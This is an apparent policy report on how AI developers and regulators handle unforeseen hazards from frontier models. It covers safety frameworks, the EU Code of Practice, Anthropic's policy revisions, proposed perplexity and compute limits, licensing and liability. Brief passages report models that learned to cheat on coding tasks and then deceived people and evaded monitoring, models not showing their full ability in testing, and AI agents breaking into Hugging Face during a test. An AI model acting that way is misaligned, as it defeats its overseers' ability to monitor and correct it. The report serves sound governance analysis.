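Few developers have voluntarily promised to search for new hazards. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, giving equal weight overall to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score. The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

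Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on finding unknown risks before release. Amazon scored 10 percent, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7 percent each. Full marks required a dedicated search process, both inside the company and with outsiders, and details of the searchers' expertise, time and access to the model. The three companies that scored above zero had only hinted that their testing might find something new.

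Companies did slightly better on watching for new risks after release. Meta scored 63 percent because its framework describes periodic workshops on possible threats and allows for entirely new areas of risk. G42 and Cohere scored 25 percent, and every other company scored 10 percent or less. But Meta acts on a new risk only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, which may be a late point to start responding.

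AI companies do almost no searching for new hazards before release, and this is a choice. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues gave a later version zero on this point, so OpenAI dropped a promise it had once been willing to make.

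These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic described its open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper but scored zero because its framework did not mention such testing. The study also checks whether a commitment exists without assessing the quality of the process behind it. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and Campos, whose earlier work supplied the criteria, is one of the study's authors. A low total may therefore partly reflect disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework is for. The total is also a poor guide to this problem because finding unknown risks before release accounts for only 5 percent of the score.

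The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision, Google DeepMind's April revision and OpenAI's new framework from May. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI documents suggest little improvement. Google DeepMind's loose promise to keep reviewing its list would probably earn 10 percent on SaferAI's scale, the score for barely acknowledging a topic. OpenAI's four categories match the Code's four specified risks, so any open search OpenAI carried out did not add a fifth. The company may have found nothing that qualified despite a thorough search, or scarcely searched at all.

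### When a developer may stop searching

Developers could fairly object that a search for unknown hazards has no end. A team that has searched for a month can always search for another month, and it could have spent that time testing for hazards that everyone agrees are real. After a disaster, any search will seem to have been too short. US workplace law keeps an employer's general duty manageable by limiting it to "recognized hazards", but the same limit here would exclude the new hazards that developers are meant to look for.

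The Code eases the burden in several ways. A developer may match the depth of its work to the size of the risk and reuse earlier assessments that still hold. The three essential characteristics rule out many candidates. A developer can also skip some of the later work for a model that is no more capable than one it has already assessed, provided it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. These provisions limit what a developer must do with a candidate, but they don't settle how long it must look for candidates. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations but gives no such figure for identification.

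Older industries handle this better by defining when the search for hazards is complete, instead of asking whether it has found them all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a technique called a hazard and operability study. Engineers take each parameter of a system, such as the pressure in a pipe, and apply a fixed set of guidewords to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". For each combination, they ask what could cause the deviation and what would follow. They can stop when they have applied every guideword to every parameter.

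An AI developer could do something similar with the Code's appendices. Pairing each of the 37 sources with each of the five types of risk gives 185 combinations, and a small team could probably write a few sentences on each within a couple of weeks. The Code does not require this exercise, which would miss any hazard whose source is not in the appendix. But developers would know when they had finished, and an official could check whether they had.

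### Complying on paper

A finite exercise is also easier to fake. A developer could have its own model fill in all 185 boxes with reassuring sentences, conclude that only the four specified risks apply, and file the result. Companies have broken simpler promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

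The Code makes a sham search riskier for the developer, because outsiders may find and publish what it missed. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must describe how it searched, justify its conclusions, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed or the developer has tried and failed to find qualified evaluators. After release, the developer must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

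These checks are weakest for the open-ended part of the search. Before release, outside evaluators and the developer's own staff both test for risks that the developer has already identified. The reporting rules also do not expressly require the developer to list the candidate hazards it considered and rejected. That list would be the best evidence of a real search, because it is hard to give convincing reasons for rejecting 40 specific hazards without having thought about them. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and show them to the Office on request, so the Office could ask for the rejected candidates and should do so routinely.

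Someone at the Office would then have to recognise when a developer's list of hazards was too thin. When the Code came out, the chairs of the group that drafted it warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to watch frontier AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record. Without such people, the Office could confirm that a developer had filled in the required sections but would struggle to notice a missing hazard.

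### Finding events without precedent

Even an honest, well-staffed team has poor tools for finding new hazards. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying events with no historical precedent as one of the field's open problems. Many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that attracted publicity over the most likely or most severe ones. No incident database can contain a kind of event that has never happened. Published taxonomies of AI risk reduce blind spots, but they can lead a team to believe its list of hazards is complete when nobody has the data to show that it is.

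Another technique, fishbone analysis, starts with a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. A team that began with several banks failing in the same hour might well trace the failures to millions of customers having identical AI advisers. But someone would first have to think of the bank failures, and the technique works poorly for harms that arise from complex interactions. Many harms also appear only after other companies have built a model into their products, long after the developer's first search.

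The Code directs developers to much of this evidence: past incidents, published research and what is known about similar models. It also mentions forecasts and expert interviews, but a developer could follow every step carefully and still miss a new kind of event.

Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that companies could already address from those that traditional risk management is not equipped to solve. Many frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on how customers will connect it to other systems and use it. They class this as a failure of implementation, and a regulator could reasonably fault a developer for never asking what happens when its model gains access to people's bank accounts. Unprecedented events are among the problems that strain traditional methods. Penalising a developer for missing one would be much harder to justify unless the regulator could point to a method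 that would have found it.

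## The case for judging the developer's process

A developer cannot honestly promise to foresee every hazard. It can promise to test each model at stated points in training, to repeat its risk assessment when the model changes, and to hold back a release until it has judged the risk acceptable. These are process commitments, which specify steps the developer will take whichever hazard appears. An official can check them without knowing anything about next year's models, for example by confirming that the developer ran its tests before giving the model internet access.

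A regulator can also penalize a company more fairly for breaking a process commitment than for missing a hazard, because any company can run a test it has promised to run.

### Management-based regulation

Legal scholars call rules of this kind management-based regulation. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in a 2003 article. A management-based rule makes the firm study its own operations, write a plan for controlling the risks it finds, follow the plan and keep records. Most safety rules instead prescribe either a method, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney, or a result, such as a limit on what the chimney emits. Management-based rules suit industries in which firms differ too much for one method to work everywhere and regulators cannot easily measure the harm from outside.

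Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is such an industry. Models vary in design, people keep finding new uses for them, and developers know far more about them than regulators do. Fixed rules can fail even against a familiar harm. If a law bans developers from using race as a variable, a model can still discriminate by using postcodes. The title contrasts a guardrail, which runs along one known road, with a leash, which works wherever the dog goes as long as somebody is holding it.

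They think management-based rules may be the only practical option for harms that are hard to specify, because such rules can force a firm to look for many kinds of harm. They would still allow fixed rules where both the danger and the remedy are well understood, so a regulator could require good process and also keep a list of hazards.

Coglianese and Crum's example of what outside review might achieve is less convincing for unforeseen hazards. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That seems plausible, but hitting a pedestrian is an obvious hazard for any car.

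### The steps in the EU's Code

Signatories to the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) mostly promise to follow processes. Measure 1.1 covers the contents of the developer's framework, Measure 1.2 its implementation and Measure 1.3 its revision. Measure 7.6 covers updates to the report that the developer must file on each model.

A developer can first catch a new capability at a trigger point, an event or amount that sets off a new assessment. The Code leaves the choice of trigger points largely to the developer, who must describe and justify them. At each one, the developer runs quick tests, which may be automatic. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives examples of possible trigger points. A developer using it would test the model at every doubling of effective compute (training computation, adjusted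 for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before giving it new tools or letting new teams use it.

None of these events is defined by a hazard, so the developer has to examine the model even when nothing seems wrong. But automatic tests measure only what their designers thought to measure. An unlisted capability would probably appear as an odd score on a test of something else, if it appeared at all.

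A full reassessment is more useful. Measures 1.2 and 7.6 require the developer to repeat the whole process, including the open search for risks, if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reason might be a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident, or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not).

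If the company deliberately changes a model, for example by giving it a new tool, it must finish reassessing the model before customers get the change. If it instead discovers an ability the model already had, it only has to update its report within a reasonable time.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months, with an exception for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. This exception handles unforeseen capabilities poorly, because users can discover new things a model can do even when the model itself has not changed.

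The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a list of hazards either, because it follows from the harm, whatever capability caused it. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A near miss may require the company to reassess its model or framework, but the company has no duty to report it, so the Office might not learn of warnings that come without serious harm.

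The Code also requires developers to look ahead. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to doubt its framework, a developer must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. In judging adequacy, it must consider how it expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months. A company knows its own product plans even if it does not know what its next model will be able to do. If it plans to connect a model to laboratory equipment in the spring, for example, it can consider now what might go wrong.

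The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. These forecasts may be wrong, and they cover only risks that already have tiers, but they can help indirectly with unlisted capabilities. A developer that reaches a tier a year earlier than it forecast has learned that it misjudged the pace of progress, which is a good reason to bring forward its next review.

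Commitment 4 requires the developer to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and, based on that, whether to continue developing, releasing or using it. A newly found risk can therefore stop a release even if the framework has no tier for it. Each update to a framework or model report also needs a change log with the date and the reasons. An official can use the log to check whether the developer changed its framework after finding a new capability, or weakened a rule just before a model would have broken it, though the log won't reveal the capability itself.

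### Anthropic's policy from version 3 onwards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to combine process commitments with firmer requirements. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

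Anthropic replaced this structure in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Four smaller revisions followed by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains these main promises about process:

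- Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report will explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess, whether it thinks the benefits justify them, and how its safeguards have changed since the last report.
- It will publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It will also do so within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.
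- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, will approve each Risk Report and share it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures.

Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards future models will need. It considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid. It had already replaced predefined tests in October 2024 with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, partly because those tests might miss emerging risks.

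This reasoning supports process commitments well. The student exercise in the hypothetical rule about viruses leaves out laboratory equipment, but a developer that had to argue more generally that its model could not help a beginner make a virus would have to consider that equipment.

Anthropic also gave up its unconditional promise to stop, for a different reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It now commits to delay only in cases involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and only if it has either a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk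 is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Uncertainty about future capabilities is a good reason for flexible tests, but not for dropping the promise to stop. The broad promise in version 2.2 covered any model capable of catastrophic harm, so it would have applied to a catastrophic capability the policy didn't list, even though the detailed rules concerned particular hazards. Version 3 therefore removed the promise that would have been most useful if an unforeseen dangerous capability had appeared. The competitive argument may still be right, but it concerns what one company should do alone, and a regulator that can bind every company need not accept it.

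*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Both points are fair. A revisable promise has some value because the company must announce any change, but it gives little protection when the company would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code, so the Code's stop rule still applies to it.

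Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

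Lotz also describes an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. This rule suits unforeseen capabilities because it applies before anyone has found a problem and gives staff two weeks to look for one. But Anthropic decides which models count and can end the experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting speed limits into law, along with requirements for risk assessment and auditing.

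### An unlisted capability from first sign to decision

The model that predicts serious illness from shopping records shows how much these steps depend on people. In the timeline below, the developer has signed the Code and follows its framework faithfully. The right-hand column lists what someone must notice for the process to work.

| Date | What happens | What somebody has to notice |
|---|---|---|
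| 3 March | Training computation doubles, which sets off automatic tests. The model's score for analysing tables of data jumps. | The jump is larger than ordinary progress would explain |
| 20 April | An engineer asks the model which of a supermarket's customers will soon stop shopping there. It does far better than the supermarket's own software. | The model is often predicting illness |
| 22 April | The engineer decides whether to tell the risk team. | A good sales tool can be a safety problem |
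| 6 May | The risk team decides whether this is a material change that requires a full reassessment. | Insurers and employers would pay for these predictions |
| June | The team tests the model on shopping records linked to medical ones. | A weak result may come from poor test data and not from a weak model |
| 15 July | Managers decide whether to release the model. | The risk may be unacceptable even though the framework has no tier for it |

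The tests in March and the meeting in July would take place even if nobody noticed anything. If the engineer looks only at how accurate the sales predictions are, the managers will still meet in July with a complete file that doesn't mention illness, and they will probably approve the release.

The Code addresses part of this problem by making developers assign responsibility for risk. The catalogue summary of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. With these roles assigned, the engineer should at least know whom to tell. A developer could also promise not to release a model until someone has explained every large, unexpected jump in its test scores. That would make the first row of the table a duty rather than a matter of luck, although an employee could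 still give a lazy explanation.

Anthropic's policy would probably not cover the illness predictions even if the engineer reported them. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to the company's other policies. The company's duty to publish an analysis of a model still in internal use applies only to misalignment and automated research. A framework that consists mostly of process can still depend on a list of hazards to determine when the process starts.

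Anthropic's experience shows that a company can be late to notice even a hazard it is looking for. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which in this case meant AI helping to double the pace of progress.

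Anthropic based that finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy sensibly allows this, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But Anthropic was already tracking acceleration, a listed hazard with a written definition, and nobody would be tracking a capability that no one had thought of. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

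### Whether process rules produce only paperwork

A company might complete all its assessments on time without learning anything from them. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge this danger, warning that without continuing oversight, firms may merely "go through the motions" and produce plans that satisfy the rule but change nothing.

Experience in other industries suggests this outcome is not inevitable. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Lori Bennear, which found reduced toxic pollution in American states that required facilities to plan how to prevent it. They also cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matthew Parrett, which found less foodborne illness after the US government required juice producers to identify and control hazards in their production.

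These studies are good evidence that required planning can reduce harm, but they provide little evidence about unforeseen hazards. Plant operators knew which toxic chemicals they used, and juice producers knew which germs to worry about. Researchers could count the pollution and illnesses afterwards, whereas a frontier developer may have no similar count of the harms its planning prevented. The juice rule also included a fixed target, a 99.999 percent reduction in the most resistant relevant germ, so planning may not have produced all of the benefit.

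To answer the paperwork objection, Coglianese and Crum propose audits by regulators or other outsiders, who would need access to information about how a firm trains and operates its models. How much this helps depends on what the auditors examine. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several failures. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The company judged that none of the failures posed more than minimal risk.

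Anyone could have found the late evaluations by checking the dates, but it took expertise to see that some of the tests were weak. The weak tests matter much more for unforeseen capabilities, because a model that doesn't show its full ability in testing will surprise people later. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may well be true, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a process commitment it finds inconvenient.

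Process commitments are harder to fake when they require a result. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that rewards people for finding ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good as the programme's participants at defeating its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing the two. An auditor could repeat that comparison, but could not measure compliance with a promise to "continue improving our testing".

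Anthropic's yearly outside review is a weaker check because it covers only adherence to procedures. A better audit would look for decisions the process changed, such as a delayed launch or a test that staff rewrote after a surprising result. If none of a company's 30 reassessments had changed anything, the auditor should suspect they were only paperwork.

Auditors could also test whether staff notice unexpected results. Many companies send their employees fake phishing emails to see who reports them. With the company's permission, an auditor could similarly plant a strange result in a model's test records and see whether anyone asks about it before the release meeting.

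## The case for protections that do not require naming the hazard

Lists, searches and process commitments all rely on somebody at the company recognising a danger. Some people conclude that no framework a developer writes for itself can cover a danger nobody has thought of, so protection must come from outside the framework. Some of them want to limit how capable models become in general, or to keep each model off the market until an authority approves it. Others expect surprises to happen anyway, and would make developers pay for the damage and help society absorb it.

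### A limit on general ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to keep people in control while AI development continues. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Their main reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, doesn't depend on any particular route to harm. It is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

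The limits need a unit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If a test text has N words, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the word that actually appeared in position i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Suppose the model gave the four words in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are about −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which sum to −4.159. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Researchers often skip the last step and report the 1.04, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

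Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for the measurement a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a single number tracks the source of many abilities, including those that no framework lists.

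Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

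A limit on training is a good answer to the problem of unforeseen capabilities. If nobody trains the model, it can't break into well-defended networks, run a laboratory or start a bank run, so a low enough limit would prevent an overshoot, a new route and an unlisted hazard.

The limit might also start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months instead of nearly three years. However, the test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement.

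Nobody yet knows where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a number, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rule.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's scores and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, push developers towards other kinds of training, and be open to gaming.

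Loss does not capture the capability gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) reports the relevant figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have a log-perplexity, a measure of loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower log-perplexity of 0.876 but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models similarly rose from 130 to 140 on the index between versions 3.5 and 3.7, with almost no change in loss.

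OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have let through nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

Kaplan's second drawback follows from the first. If developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers. A model that finds a way to collect rewards without doing the task may learn to cheat more generally. As 极客慢生活 recounts, Anthropic found in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

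A perplexity limit could be easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any word containing that letter, and since −ln p grows without bound as p approaches zero, one "zebra" in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training data and algorithms.

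Comparing companies is an easier problem. Models predict tokens (words or pieces of words), and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If the four-word example had eight tokens and the same total of −4.159, its perplexity would drop from 2.83 to 1.68 even though the model had predicted the text no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text.

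A limit would also have to cover models that companies do not release. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, identifies three unreleased models on Anthropic's curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on the index of overall ability.

Larsen and colleagues worry about stored-up progress too. Under a limit on pretraining, companies could keep discovering better methods without using them, and abilities might then jump when the limit rose or somebody broke it. They still think the proposal would be good, because even a temporary limit would provide more time and developers could add other measures later. That seems right. Kaplan's figures are a strong reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but neither company proposes to do so. Pachocki's wording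 is "perplexity and other measurements".

### Counting computation

Governments already use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. These thresholds only trigger duties, but some proposals for international agreements would cap training computation and enforce the cap by tracking AI chips.

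Computation is attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as the same amount of computation yields more capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributes much recent progress to better algorithms and warns that the 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended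 a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Two years of that would cut it to a ninth, so a tenfold lower threshold would last only slightly more than two years before the same ability fell below it again.

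backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figures include reinforcement learning, and fears that groups with unmonitored chips may soon be able to train dangerous models. That would undermine any international agreement that relies on monitoring the largest computing centres. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest could still be above the threshold.

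A measure of computation includes reinforcement learning but misses gains in efficiency. Perplexity reflects more efficient pretraining, though not reinforcement learning. An agreement that used both would be harder to get around, although a company with very efficient reinforcement learning might still manage it.

### Approval before release

When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a licensing system would prevent a company from releasing it until officials were satisfied. Under the power to block unsafe models that US senators were discussing in September, the company could release the model unless officials found a reason to stop it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed something similar to licensing in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023: an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their deployment.

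Drug approval in the United States once stopped a hazard that nobody had named. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide there. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept sending it back because the evidence of safety was too weak. She did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects. Doctors established that only in late 1961, after it had harmed thousands of children in other countries.

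AI regulators would find it harder to repeat this success. A drug trial can reveal an unexpected side effect because doctors record whatever illnesses the patients develop. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a staged release, first to ten thousand people and then to a million, with someone recording every kind of harm. That might reveal that a model can run a laboratory or predict illness from shopping records, but it would not reveal the bank run, which happens only once copies of the model manage millions of people's savings.

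Without such a trial, reviewers would depend on tests for familiar hazards and on the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would probably catch a model that exceeded a known threshold, but they could easily approve one whose danger neither they nor the developer had considered.

Approval before release would also have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. A regulator could require a licence for training instead, but it would then have to decide whether to grant one before anyone could test the model.

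Licensing also delays harmless models, because they wait in the same queue as dangerous ones. If a harmless model would have helped doctors catch cancers earlier, the delay harms some patients.

### Making developers pay for surprises

Liability avoids most of these drawbacks. If a model never hurts anyone, its developer pays little beyond insurance premiums, and no official has to guess what the model might do. The developer, which knows the model best, decides how careful to be.

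Ordinary negligence law is poorly suited to unforeseen capabilities. A victim must usually show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, which is why California alleges in its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. Under this rule, a developer is not liable for a harm it could not reasonably have foreseen.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. However, the directive keeps the development-risk defence from the 1985 law it replaces. Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member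 states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

Courts have read the defence narrowly. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. For part of the period, no test could show which bags carried the virus, but the judge still rejected the defence because the producers knew that some blood was infected. By the same reasoning, a developer could hardly use the defence for an overshoot, where everyone knew about the hazard and only its size was surprising. The outcome is less certain for a new route to a known hazard. For an unlisted hazard, the defence could well succeed, so victims would have the least protection in the cases that frameworks are most likely to miss. Victims might reply that everyone knows AI models develop surprising abilities, but a court would probably find that too general, because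 accepting it would abolish the defence for AI.

"Scientific knowledge" is also an odd standard for a model that only its developer can study. If the developer hasn't looked for a defect, there may be no scientific knowledge of it. The defence weakens over time, though, because a developer that keeps running a model on its own servers still controls it. Once outside researchers publish the defect, the developer can no longer claim that nobody could have discovered it.

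In two of the report's invented cases, the victims might have no claim even without the defence. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. It would therefore not compensate savers who lost money in the bank run or people who lost their insurance because a model predicted they would fall ill.

Full strict liability would make the developer pay for a wider range of harms, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. This could give some protection even against dangers the developer can't imagine. As the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980, strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they undertake it. A developer that expected to pay for every unforeseen harm might release a model to fewer customers, or wait another month, without having identified a specific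 hazard.

This incentive is weaker for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion believes that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, which gives it a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, although an insurer would have to price an event with no precedent.

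The term "strict liability" can also be misleading. Under the usual American test for abnormally dangerous activities, strict liability applies only if the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, so a court would still have to decide what people could have foreseen, at least in general terms.

### Helping society absorb the harm

Compensation comes after the damage, so some people put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem" and compares it to cybersecurity, which protects the internet through many tools, standards and emergency teams instead of one law.

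The best examples work whatever the cause of the trouble. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent during most of the trading day. Regulators introduced such halts after the crash of 1987, and in March 2020 they stopped trading four times as investors reacted to a pandemic. A similar brake on very fast withdrawals could slow the bank run even if nobody at the banks knew that copies of a model can reason alike. Better ventilation in public buildings would slow an airborne virus whether it came from an animal, a skilled chemist or an AI system operating a laboratory.

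Someone still has to choose what to protect, but a list of banks, hospitals and power stations changes far more slowly than a list of what AI models can do. Most of these measures are also useful even if no AI hazard appears.

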